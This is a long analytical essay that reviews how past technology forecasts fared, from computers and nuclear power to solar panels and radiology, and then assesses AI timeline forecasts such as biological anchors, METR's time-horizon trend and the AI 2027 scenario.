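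Newer forecasts may also be too high. In 2025 the median LEAP expert expected driverless cars to provide 7.3% of American ride-hailing trips in 2027. Mayland assumed that the share would double every year from 0.27% in late 2024, reaching 1.1% at the end of 2026, 2.2% in 2027 and 17.3% in 2030. Waymo's rides have a little more than tripled since late 2024, which would put the share at around 0.9% if the total number of trips hasn't changed. From there, the share would have to grow about eightfold in a year to reach the experts' figure.

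### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto in 2016 that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it was obvious that AI would read scans better than radiologists within five years, though he said it might take ten.

Hospitals did not follow the advice. In 2025 American programmes offered about 1,200 training places in diagnostic radiology, a record, and radiologists' average pay was almost 50% higher than in 2015. The forecast about AI's ability was much better than the advice. In the first results of a Swedish breast-screening trial of 80,000 women, reported in 2023, radiologists who used AI found at least as many cancers as those who didn't, and did 44% less scan reading.

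That saving didn't reduce the need for radiologists, partly because doctors order more scans each year and radiologists also perform procedures and advise other doctors. Hinton told The New York Times in 2025 that his 2016 remark was too broad and that he had meant only image analysis. A medical student who avoided radiology in 2016 because of the remark would have given up a well-paid career in growing demand.

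### Whether abilities come early and use comes late

Mathematics and radiology suggest that AI gains abilities sooner than people expect and that people adopt it later, but other cases don't fit this pattern. Revenue was nearly twice what the 2025 survey expected. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic together would reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and according to Todd they had reached $100 billion by July. Most of the LEAP panel expected people to use AI for 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7%. But Todd notes that AI has not yet had large effects on total output or employment, which is what most forecasters expected.

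Driverless cars don't fit the pattern well either, because the ability to drive without a human came late. In 2020 Waymo's cars could drive alone only in a small area that the company had mapped in detail, so customers and regulators were not the only obstacles.

Executives with cars to sell made most of the promises for 2020, while the forecasts that proved too cautious came mainly from panels and contests whose members had nothing to sell. This difference could partly explain why forecasts were too cautious about what AI would be able to do but too optimistic about how soon it would be used. The panels' own errors suggest that it isn't the whole explanation. They were too optimistic about machines that somebody has to build and install, such as those for hydrogen, carbon capture and probably driverless taxis, and too pessimistic about software for mathematics and programming.

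Reliability probably explains part of the difference. A system with a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each attempt has a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts, and a proof checker can easily discard the failures. A car that makes a dangerous mistake once in 10,000 miles would make 27,000 of them in the distance that Waymo has driven. AI that drafts letters or code is somewhere in between, because users can correct its mistakes, and it has spread quickly. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the skill behind the Riemann proof won't carry over to work such as planning a wedding, where no program can check the answer.

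### From short horizons to long ones

Most of these forecasts looked ahead between eight months and five years. The AI researchers' date of 2054 for a famous mathematical problem was a long-range forecast, and AI reached that milestone within two years. But a forecast of a date decades away can be proved wrong by 2026 only if the event has already happened, which means the forecast was too late. If someone in 2024 predicted 2054 for something that will happen in 2090, nobody can know yet that the forecast was too early. The long-range AI forecasts that events have already settled therefore make forecasters look more cautious than the full set eventually will. By contrast, the failed predictions that Armstrong and Sotala studied were all too early.

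So far, short-range accuracy hasn't shown whose long-range views to trust. People who agree about next year's benchmark scores can still disagree completely about what those scores will lead to. The institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and the risks of catastrophe they expected by 2100. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to surpass humans at every task by 2030 forecast the 2025 results about as well as those who expected it later.

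Frequent revision also makes short-range forecasters look more accurate than anyone can be over a long horizon. Metaculus's forecast for the Olympiad was close four months beforehand, and Todd's forecasts had improved by the end of 2025, after a year of surprises. Someone deciding in 2026 about a power station or a pension for 2045 can't wait for such revisions.

The tournament's next questions fall due in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022, the specialists gave this a 9% chance and the superforecasters 1%.

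## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Every forecast treats something as fixed, because nobody can work out what would happen if everything changed at once. The last column of the table lists what the forecasters in each of the eight cases wrongly assumed would stay the same.

| Case | Forecast | Method | Type of error | Wrongly held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large computers, 1945–1967 | A few large machines will do most computing | Calculation from existing machines and prices | Direction | The vacuum tube; later, the high price of a small computer |
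| Small computers, 1965–1975 | Denser chips; small, cheap, plentiful computers | Trend extrapolation | Timing and use | The yearly doubling of components; the pace of gains in speed |
| Survey of inventions, 1937 | Thirteen inventions will spread | Expert judgement | Omission | The decades that inventions used to take |
| Nuclear energy, 1933 and 1974 | No power from atoms; later, far too much | Reasoning from experiments; trend extrapolation | Ruling out something possible; later, size of the change | One way of splitting atoms; later, the growth of electricity demand |
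| *The Year 2000*, 1967 | 100 innovations very likely by 2000 | Expert judgement | Overconfidence | Nothing common to the failures |
| Solar power, from 2000 | Slow growth, slowly falling costs | Scenarios, models and expert elicitation | Size of the change | Yearly installations; a minimum cost |
| Human-level AI, from 1950 | Machines able to do any human work by 1985 | Judgement | Timing | The pace of early successes |
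| AI results due by 2026 | Slow gains in mathematics; driverless cars everywhere | Contests and panels; company promises | Timing, in both directions | For mathematics, the earlier pace of progress |

The last column is suspiciously easy to fill in, because anyone who knows how a forecast failed can find an assumption that stopped being true. In 1965, Moore also assumed a fixed rate, with ten more years of yearly doubling, and he was nearly right. An explanation of these failures is useful only if a forecaster could have applied it beforehand.

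### Calculations about parts that engineers replaced

McCulloch's estimate that a brain made of vacuum tubes would need Niagara Falls was sound for vacuum tubes. In *Uncertainty and Technological Change*, the economist Nathan Rosenberg describes a similar case from 1940. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences studied gas turbines, the type of engine used in jets, and concluded that one would weigh 15 pounds per horsepower, while piston engines weighed little more than one. Within a year British engineers were running a turbine that weighed 0.4 pounds per horsepower.

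A few years after the first aeroplanes flew, the astronomer William Pickering calculated how much power a fast one would need. The power needed to overcome air resistance grows with the cube of the speed. Since 30 horsepower gave 40 miles an hour, 100 miles an hour would take

30 × (100/40)³ ≈ 470 horsepower.

Pickering concluded that aeroplanes had no hope of racing against trains or cars. *Arthur C. Clarke warns us about bold confident predictions* (2017), which reprints a 1962 chapter by the science fiction writer, gives this example. The plane Charles Lindbergh flew across the Atlantic in 1927 could reach about 130 miles an hour with about 220 horsepower, while Pickering's formula gives more than 1,000 horsepower for that speed. The power needed still rose with the cube of speed, but designers had learned to build aircraft with much less drag.

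A forecaster can guard against this mistake by naming the part that the calculation depends on, as McCulloch did. It is much harder to know whether anyone will replace that part. The size of the gap is little help in predicting this. Engineers have cut the power that an electronic switch uses by a factor of more than ten billion since 1949, but they haven't made carbon capture any cheaper in fifty years.

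Rutherford and Dreyfus also judged a technology by parts that were later replaced, Rutherford when he dismissed atomic power and Dreyfus when he doubted digital computers. The nuclear forecasts of 1974 and the International Energy Agency's solar projections failed because of wrong assumptions about growth. Forecasts calculated from existing parts usually underestimate a technology, but those based on an assumption about growth can be too high or too low. The nuclear forecasts were too high because demand for electricity slowed down, and the solar projections were too low because installations sped up.

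### Visible trends

Albright credited the good computing forecasts in *The Year 2000* to a trend already visible in 1967. Albright also suggested that such a trend lasts because lower costs let more people try new ideas, some of which lower costs again.

The military forecasts for 2020 fit this explanation. If half-right statements count as right, 36 of the 38 statements about information technology came true, compared with 30 of the 43 about weapons, armour and vehicles. A gap that large would arise by chance about once in 230 times. If half-right statements count as wrong, the figures fall to 32 and 27, and the gap would arise by chance about once in 29 times. But Kott and Perconti say the reasons for the gap are far from obvious, and suggest that the gap may also depend on how mature the technologies were.

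A visible trend is not enough to make a long-range forecast reliable. American electricity use had grown steadily for decades, and the Atomic Energy Commission's forecast failed when that growth slowed. Albright's loop may explain why the trend in computing lasted longer. Cheaper chips let more people buy computers and experiment with them, and something similar happened with solar panels. Reactors became more expensive, and few organisations could afford to experiment with one. Forecasters in the 1960s could not have relied on this distinction, because they expected experience to make reactors cheaper too.

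Even when a trend continues, it may not settle the main question. Drucker and Ware both expected computing to become very cheap, but Drucker concluded that companies would share large computers, while Ware concluded that small ones would be plentiful. Many solar experts had a long record of falling prices but still forecast a much slower fall.

Albright compared nine whole fields, and only computing and communication stood out, so something else about that field could explain its success equally well. A better test would sort the hundred innovations by whether anyone had measured a trend behind them in 1967, then compare the scores within each field.

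### Uses that nobody had thought of

According to Rosenberg, much of the uncertainty about an invention remains after engineers have made it work. The patent lawyers at Bell Laboratories at first refused to patent the laser, because light had never been important in communications. Their refusal was more reasonable than it sounds, because a laser is no use to a telephone company without glass fibres that can carry its light a long way, and the fibres of the early 1960s couldn't. In 1966 the best transatlantic telephone cable carried 138 conversations at once. In 1988 the first transatlantic optical-fibre cable carried 40,000.

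Rosenberg argues that the value of one invention often depends on another that doesn't exist yet. People also tend to think of a new technology as a supplement to the one they know. Guglielmo Marconi expected radio to carry private messages to places that wires couldn't reach, such as ships, and did not think of broadcasting. For a long time people saw the steam engine only as a pump for mines. In 1956 Howard Aiken said it would be an amazing coincidence if a machine for solving differential equations also suited a department store's billing, although General Electric had by then been using a computer for business for two years.

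Even when its use is obvious, a technology can take decades to spread. Power stations date from the early 1880s, but in 1910 only a quarter of American factories used electric power. By 1930 the share was three quarters. Owners had to redesign a factory to get the full benefit, and many waited until the old building wore out.

This account fits the small computer very well, since even Intel could think of no home use for one except storing recipes. It also fits the 1937 survey's newspaper printed by radio. It doesn't fit solar or nuclear power, where forecasters were wrong by a factor of ten or more even though everyone knew what the technology was for. Greenberger is a different kind of counterexample, because in 1964 he foresaw most of what people would do with networked computers but was wrong about who would supply the service.

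Rosenberg admits that his evidence is anecdotal. He chose the inventions for their economic importance, so they can't show how often people foresee uses correctly, and he repeats the doubtful story about Thomas Watson and the tiny market for computers. He also goes too far when he says that decision-makers lack even a slightly informative probability distribution. That may be true of the laser's uses in 1960, but Farmer and Lafond's wide error ranges for costs are still informative.

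In a reply printed with Rosenberg's paper, the economic historian Joel Mokyr added another source of uncertainty, the resistance of people who dislike an invention or expect to lose from it. Nuclear power is the clearest example among the eight cases.

Old technologies can also do better than expected. After steamships appeared, builders of sailing ships improved them so much that crews shrank by two thirds. *The manifold problems of technology forecasting* gives the example of railways, which people expected to replace the horse. But passengers and goods still had to get to the station, and there was more to carry as railways helped the economy grow, so the number of horses in Britain kept rising until 1905. Radiologists have had a similar experience with AI so far.

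### Nerve and imagination

Clarke thought people who wrongly call something impossible fail in one of two ways. In a failure of nerve, they have all the relevant facts but refuse to accept what follows from them. For example, in 1941 the astronomer J. W. Campbell calculated that a rocket would have to weigh a million tons at take-off to carry one pound to the Moon and back. Clarke put the real figure at about one ton. Campbell's mathematics was correct, but he assumed a wasteful route and such a low acceleration that the rocket would burn most of its fuel overcoming gravity near the ground. The rocket pioneer Robert Goddard had published better results years before.

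A failure of imagination occurs when the decisive fact is still undiscovered and the forecaster doesn't allow for it. The main example in *Arthur C. Clarke: use your imagination to see the future* (2017), a reprint of Clarke's next chapter, is the philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could never learn what the stars are made of. By the 1860s astronomers were using the spectroscope to identify elements in stars from their light.

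Clarke put Rutherford in this second group, which seems right because nobody knew about fission in 1933. The 1937 committee's omission of the jet engine looks more like a failure of nerve, because Frank Whittle's patent was public. So does the caution of energy experts who feared ridicule if they predicted an 80% fall in the cost of solar power.

Other examples are harder to classify. In May 1945 Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, calculated correctly that a very long-range rocket would have to be more than 90% fuel. He let the House of Lords conclude that it would be useless. Clarke calls this a failure of nerve, but he also says the conclusion was true in the spring and false by the summer, when the atomic bomb made even a small payload worth delivering. A rocket that could carry a five-ton bomb between continents would weigh about 200 tons, compared with 14 for the German V-2.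 The Soviet Union built one and used it to launch the first satellite. Cherwell's calculation remained correct, so the case is at least as good an example of Rosenberg's complementary inventions as of a failure of nerve.

Clarke's scheme covers only people who expected too little. He thought too much imagination was much rarer, but the eight cases include many examples of it, from Simon's prediction of machines that could do any human work to the nuclear forecasts of 1974. Mokyr observes that forecasters fifty years earlier had plenty of imagination. They expected routine space travel and governments with total control over information, and most of what they imagined was wrong.

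Clarke concluded that anything theoretically possible will be achieved if people want it enough. No failure could refute this, because one could always say that people hadn't wanted the thing enough. The claim also gives no date, and the date is what most forecasters got wrong.

### Popper's argument

The philosopher Karl Popper argued that some predictions are impossible in principle. His target was what he called historicism, the belief that history follows laws from which people can foretell the future of society, as Marx thought he could foretell the end of capitalism. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper summed up the argument in five steps:

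1. The growth of knowledge strongly influences human history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no theory of history can do for history what theoretical physics does for matter.
5. Therefore historicism, which aims at such a theory, fails.

Few people would dispute the first step, that new knowledge can change history. *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) gives antibiotics as an example.

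Popper supported the second step by saying that we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow. The blogger naimisha_forest illustrates this with the internet in *Can we predict the future course of history?* If someone in 1957 had known clearly what the internet would be and how it would work, that knowledge would have existed in 1957. Popper accepted that this was not a logical proof, but said he had given one elsewhere, meant to show that no scientific predictor, whether a person or a calculating machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods.

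Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that the short version of Popper's argument is true only by definition. A teacher could tell a class that nobody can answer exam questions they don't know the answer to. That would be true, but it wouldn't show that the exam contains any such questions. Similarly, Popper's definition of future knowledge doesn't show that there will be any. The objection is correct, but it matters little in practice, because people have kept learning things that nobody anticipated, and even Mises Wire expects this to continue.

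The third step has a larger gap. If some future knowledge is unpredictable, it follows only that we can't predict the parts of history that depend on it. Popper said this too, and he allowed predictions of what will happen under stated conditions. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought this was possible only because the solar system is isolated and repetitive, whereas modern society is neither.

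### Moore's law as a test

Moore's 1965 forecast came close even though he could not have described all the improvements it depended on, because some had not been thought of yet. He predicted only their combined effect.

Forecasters can predict overall progress without knowing which discoveries will succeed if progress depends on many small discoveries and it hardly matters which of them work. Suppose a technology can benefit from a hundred equally valuable improvements, each with an independent 50% chance of success. Nobody can say which will work, but there is about a 96% chance that between 40 and 60 of them will. If the technology instead depends on a single discovery with a 50% chance, it is as likely to fail as to succeed. Chips in the 1960s were closer to the first situation, and atomic power in 1933 was closer to the second.

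Popper distinguished laws, which hold everywhere, from trends, which can stop when the conditions behind them change. He agreed that trends exist and are useful to know about, but denied that anyone could base an unconditional prediction on one. Moore's 1975 forecast supports this view. It failed because Moore didn't yet know that stray particles could erase the memory chips he was counting on.

A published forecast can change what happens. McDonough points out that capitalists could read Marx and change their practices to prevent the revolution he predicted. Chip makers, by contrast, read Moore's law and worked to keep up with it, which helped the forecast come true.

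The argument still rules out a full description of a discovery before anyone makes it, and so rules out any forecast that needs one. It doesn't rule out a partial description, such as the one Szilard had in 1934, when he worked out the nuclear chain reaction without knowing which element would sustain it. It also doesn't rule out forecasting a discovery's date or probability. When Demis Hassabis predicted in 2025 that AI would soon solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, he didn't need to know the solution.

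Popper's argument should explain omissions better than it explains the other types of error in the table, but it accounts for less than half of what the 1937 committee missed. Eight of the omissions on Townes's list fell within the committee's horizon, and only three of them (nuclear energy, the transistor and the laser) depended on discoveries that nobody had yet made.

### Whether specialists do worse

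Clarke concluded from Rutherford's mistake that a distinguished but elderly scientist is almost certainly right when he says that something is possible, and very probably wrong when he says that it is impossible. Clarke offered this rule as an observation and did not count cases. Nobody collects the correct claims of impossibility, such as an old physicist's statement that a perpetual motion machine wouldn't work.

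Clarke's other examples mostly point the opposite way. Pickering, Campbell and Simon Newcomb were astronomers writing about aeroplanes and rockets. Newcomb, who in Clarke's judgement did not understand aerodynamics, was arguing that practical flight was impossible at about the time the Wright brothers achieved it. The people who knew most about rockets, such as Goddard, were right.

The studies that compared specialists with other people don't show that specialists forecast worse. Wise found no difference. Tetlock and colleagues found that specialists did better on nuclear weapons but not on borders, and in the 2022 tournament specialists and superforecasters did about equally well. Dreyfus, an outsider, did better than the insiders for a while, but he is one person, and people remember him because he was partly right.

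Simple models are harder for forecasters to beat. They gave more reliable ranges than experts did for the costs of energy technologies, and in the tournament a plain extrapolation was at least as accurate as the forecasters' combined forecast.

But a simple model needs a series of past measurements. There was none for atomic power in 1933, and no such series could have shown whether North Korea would build a bomb. Fye and colleagues also found that experts were better at forecasting whether something would happen, while quantitative methods were better at forecasting when. This suggests that specialists often forecast less accurately than a simple model when the quantity has a long record, but can be worth consulting when it doesn't. The evidence for both claims is thin, and extrapolation has also failed, as in the forecast that solar power could supply a fifth of the world's energy by 2027.

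### Which quantities people could forecast

The cases differ most in how far wrong the numbers were.

| Quantity | Forecast made in | Years ahead | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory of a computer | 1950 | 50 | About right |
| Components on a chip | 1965 | 10 | Twice too high |
| Carbon dioxide in the air | 1972 | 28 | 3% too high |
| Price of solar modules, from data up to 2013 | 2015 | 11 | Three to four times too high, but within the stated range |
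| American nuclear capacity | 1974 | 26 | 9 to 14 times too high |
| World solar capacity | 2000 | 20 | About 40 times too low |

A longer horizon did not always mean a larger error. The carbon dioxide level in the air changes slowly because each year's emissions add only a little to the total. The number of components on a chip and the amount of memory in a computer grew enormously, but that growth depended on many engineers improving the same thing for decades while buyers kept paying for the improvements.

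The two worst forecasts were of how much people would build. That depends on costs, but also on demand, subsidies and public opinion, any of which can change within a few years. When growth compounds, even a modest error in the yearly rate eventually makes the forecast very wrong. If a forecaster expects 10% growth a year and the real figure is 25%, the forecast is too low by a factor of about 3.6 after ten years and 13 after twenty. Six forecasts can't establish a general rule, and Ware's overestimate of future computer speeds shows that hardware forecasts can fail too.

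Some explanations fit only one or two of the cases. Secrecy explains why the 1937 committee missed radar, but it had little to do with the forecasts for computers or solar power. Changes in government support affected nuclear and solar power much more than the price of a home computer. Commercial or institutional interest probably encouraged the promises about driverless cars, and perhaps the nuclear forecasts, since the Atomic Energy Commission's duties included promoting nuclear power. The wording of questions matters most in the surveys about human-level AI, where the same researchers gave dates 69 years apart for two descriptions of nearly the same achievement.

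## How much confidence forecasts of transformative AI deserve

Many people cite past failures as a reason to ignore every date that anyone gives for transformative AI. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Experts have often been badly wrong about technology ten or more years ahead, even when they had good data.
2. Transformative AI is harder to forecast than most technologies, because nobody has built it, people disagree about what would count, and it may depend on discoveries that nobody has made.
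3. So forecasts of transformative AI deserve even less confidence than the earlier forecasts did.
4. Nobody should base decisions on forecasts that deserve so little confidence.
5. So people should plan as if transformative AI were not coming soon.

The first three steps are mostly right but easy to overstate. Tarsney (2023), in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism*, quotes Tetlock's claim that political and economic forecasters can predict nothing beyond the obvious ten years ahead. Tarsney replies that Tetlock's own data are less bleak, because experts' accuracy fell towards chance but stayed significantly above it.

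The conclusion doesn't follow, because "not soon" is also a forecast. A government that designs a pension for 2045 assuming most people will still live from wages is betting that transformative AI won't arrive for almost twenty years. Any doubt the first three steps raise about a forecast that it will arrive in 2030 applies to that bet too.

Transitions large enough to count as transformative are rare. Humanity has gone through two, to agriculture and to industry, in about 10,000 years, which gives a base rate of about 0.4% for any twenty-year period. A sceptic could use that figure as a forecast, and it would have been sensible in 1900, but it is much too low now that AI can prove famous theorems.

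Past forecasts also erred in both directions. Forecasters expected about ten times too much nuclear power and far too little solar power. Someone who therefore distrusts a forecast that transformative AI will arrive in 2035 should be less sure both that it won't arrive by 2029 and that it will arrive by 2060.

Forecasts that continued a measured trend have a somewhat better record than those that relied on opinion. But while people can measure AI's computing power, test scores and research speed, they can't measure the distance to transformative AI, so every forecast needs some assumption about how those measurements relate to that distance.

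### Biological anchors

The best-known attempt to make that connection uses the human brain. Ajeya Cotra wrote it at Open Philanthropy. Cotra (2020), in *Draft report on AI timelines*, warned that it might contain errors and asked readers not to post its main charts on social media. The method has four steps:

1. Estimate how much calculation a brain does. Cotra's central figure was about 10^15 operations a second.
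2. Estimate how much calculation it would take to train a machine that could transform the world. Cotra used six comparisons with biology, or anchors. The lowest is the calculation one brain does in its first billion seconds (about 32 years), which is 10^24 operations. The highest is all the calculation that animals' nervous systems have done in the course of evolution, about 10^41. Most of the others assume a neural network that is roughly as powerful as a brain and learns the way today's networks do.
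3. Decide how much weight each anchor deserves. Epoch AI explains that Cotra divided 90% among the anchors and kept 10% for the possibility that all of them were much too low.
4. Work out when somebody could afford the training, given that calculation gets cheaper, algorithms need less of it and budgets grow.

The result was an even chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

The date depends on how fast affordable training grows and how much of it a transformative model needs. As a simplified example, suppose the price of calculation halves every 2.5 years, better algorithms halve the amount needed every 2.5 years, and spending doubles every two years, all close to what Cotra assumed. The training a company can afford then doubles 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.5 = 1.3 times a year, or grows tenfold every 2.6 years. OpenAI's GPT-3, a leading language model in 2020, took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train.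 If a transformative model needed ten billion times as many, a company could afford it after about 26 years, in 2046.

In this example, a thousandfold error in the brain estimate moves the date by only eight years. Errors in the rates matter more. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that algorithms were halving the computation needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, affordable training grows tenfold every 1.4 years, and the date moves from 2046 to 2034.

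Like Cotra's method, McCulloch's 1949 calculation about vacuum tubes and Niagara Falls started from the brain. Cotra's method is better in one important respect, because it allows for components improving every year, whereas McCulloch could only say that they would have to improve. But Cotra still had to assume how machines would learn and how quickly researchers would find better algorithms.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI, objected to the whole approach in 2021, arguing that the amount of computation a brain or evolution uses is a poor guide to how much a machine of a different design would need. As one example, he cited the roboticist Hans Moravec, who in 1988 used a similar comparison to predict that computers would have human-level power by about 2010. Computers reached Moravec's figure of ten trillion operations a second several years early, but they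 did not think like people.

Cotra's lowest anchor has failed in the same way. By 2025 developers had trained models using several hundred times 10^24 operations, and none of them transformed the world. Cotra had expected this anchor to fail and gave it little weight.

Karnofsky, who had asked for the research, defended it on his blog, Cold Takes, as the best available method for making a best guess, though he admitted that it had little history behind it compared with climate modelling. In a follow-up, he said it was meant to bound the date rather than pinpoint it. That use is reasonable, but the upper bound is not very firm, since changing one rate moves it by twelve years.

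In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, the blogger Scott Alexander says Cotra was right that larger models would keep improving, which many critics doubted. He also concludes that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible, and that most informed people now expect general AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s.

Cotra shortened her forecast sooner than most. In 2022 she brought her median forward to 2040, partly because she had come to think that AI able to automate AI research would be enough. In a 2023 discussion she gave a median of 13 years, or about 2036, for machines that could do almost all remote work. She now works at METR, and in November 2026 she said that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). She was describing what that evidence suggests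 at face value, not giving a new median.

### Extending METR's line

METR measures AI progress by task length, which people can observe, rather than by comparison with the brain. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long humans take, that the model completes half the time. In METR's early data, this horizon doubled about every seven months.

*Advice for a (young) investigator*, a talk at CBMM, an MIT research centre, extended the seven-month doubling trend and projected that models would be able to do tasks that take a person a full day in early 2027. Models reached that level sooner. By September 2026 the strongest ones could do nearly all of METR's long tasks, so its tests gave no reliable figure above 16 hours (Ballerano, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra è davvero AGI o non siamo ancora capaci di misurarla?*). After METR added longer tasks, the best models reached about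 a working week in November, and the doubling time was about 3.6 months (Faisal, 2026, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*). On the seven-month trend, models would have reached a week in mid-2028.

Extending the line again, from a 40-hour week to a working year of 2,000 hours, requires a 50-fold increase, or about 5.6 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that would take 20 months, until the middle of 2028, and at seven months per doubling, it would take until early 2030.

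The result of this simple arithmetic is hard to interpret. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, describe "huge weaknesses" in using the line to predict when AI will replace programmers. Nobody knows how long the horizon would have to be, or whether any finite horizon would be long enough. They also say that people disagree strongly about whether the doublings should keep getting faster.

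In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that, among tasks that take people between about 2 and 30 minutes, the longer ones are hardly any more difficult for AI. This made a tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the early growth in the horizon may have been unusually easy. Above 30 minutes, the relationship between task length and difficulty is close to a straight line, which makes the measure more trustworthy for today's models.

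The tasks also have to resemble the work people want done. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added some tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

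Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares METR's line with data from inside two AI companies. At an 80% success rate, AI could handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extending METR's line gave estimates 33 and 41 times as long. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if work inside OpenAI follows the same trend with a delay, that delay is about a year and a half. But Naam found that between June and October OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than the line, so the delay is getting longer.

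An 80% threshold may exaggerate the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. If an agent finishes nearly half of its three-hour tasks but fails at one in five 16-minute tasks, its failures probably have little to do with length. Success rates also differed by type of task, with 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing some of the code that runs finished models.

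### The AI 2027 scenario

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario based on the same kind of trend. In it, a leading company uses AI agents to write its code, which speeds up its research and produces better agents. By early 2027 AI does all the programming. It then takes over the research too, and superintelligence follows by the end of the year.

The scenario is unusually easy to check because it gives numbers and dates. In August 2025, commenters on the forum thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) noted that OpenAI's new GPT-5 had an 80% time horizon of 25 minutes, far below the four hours that the scenario's curve reached by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. They and their colleagues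 have kept publishing new forecasts.

| When | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Superintelligence, in the scenario | End of 2027 |
| About January 2026 | A company would sooner lose all its programmers than its AI (Kokotajlo) | Late 2029 |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | A company would sooner lose all its human researchers than its AI (Kokotajlo) | Even chance before 2029 |
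| November 2026 | The same, all the forecasters | Probably 2027 |

Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains the change in April. They had shortened their estimate of the current doubling time, in Kokotajlo's case from 5.5 months to 4. A new model had also impressed Kokotajlo, and he lowered the time horizon he thought AI would need from three years to one.

The change in November came mainly from one study. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving on well-defined tasks at about twice their earlier rate. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought the true multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3, and attributed roughly 80% of the acceleration to AI. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a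 factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. Even the most aggressive of their models had put the chance of such a speedup in November 2026 below 4%.

They then used several methods to estimate when AI would replace human researchers, and got dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Most of the methods rely on recent data from the same company, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among independent methods would be. The starting figure is also uncertain. At the low end of METR's range, AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

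Outsiders can't check the figure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence its researchers had found most informative. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026) reports that some sceptics think the company simply bought more computing power. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration, but Naam cites two economists who found that spending and other inputs explain much of it.

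But the surprise was real, and people who don't publish scenarios shared it. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that METR's team had not expected much acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3 for the year. Other recent forecasts predicted change too early. Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, recalls that the main dangers people warned of in 2023 and 2024 did not arrive on schedule.

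### Will faster research run away?

Even if AI soon does most AI research, transformative AI may not follow quickly. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop in which AI improves AI into stages. Better AI has to supply more research labour, that labour has to produce more research even if the company has no additional chips for experiments, and the research has to produce better AI. If any stage is weak, progress speeds up for a while and then slows.

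Davidson thinks METR's findings rule out the view that extra labour hardly matters without more chips, because extra labour from AI had already roughly doubled the pace. A shortage of chips could still limit progress later. Research may also come to depend on ever larger training runs if some new algorithms show their advantage only in larger models.

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers for a podcast, thinks the feedback from AI doing AI research will be strong. Earlier in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) he expects it by 2030. AI became extremely good at mathematics because a program can check a proof, and Patel argues that AI research is similar because researchers can measure whether a change makes a model better or cheaper to train. He expects AI to match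 the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and then to make many years of progress in one.

A critic, Cindy Wu, replied that most of the work lies in deciding what to measure, since a model can raise its score without becoming more useful. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, answers that real improvements have carried over from one measure to another. Researchers developed the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, but it also works for images and much else. Patel is right about the transformer, but people chose those measures and noticed that the design was general. The useless tests that models designed for METR suggest that AI can't yet choose useful measures itself.

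Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, doubts that better software alone can keep progress accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. His median forecast for full automation is 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he gives about a 20% chance that an explosion driven by software alone will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. The two agreed that the difference between 20% and 50% is not huge, and that either figure is high enough to require a serious plan.

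### Slow adoption and imagined magic

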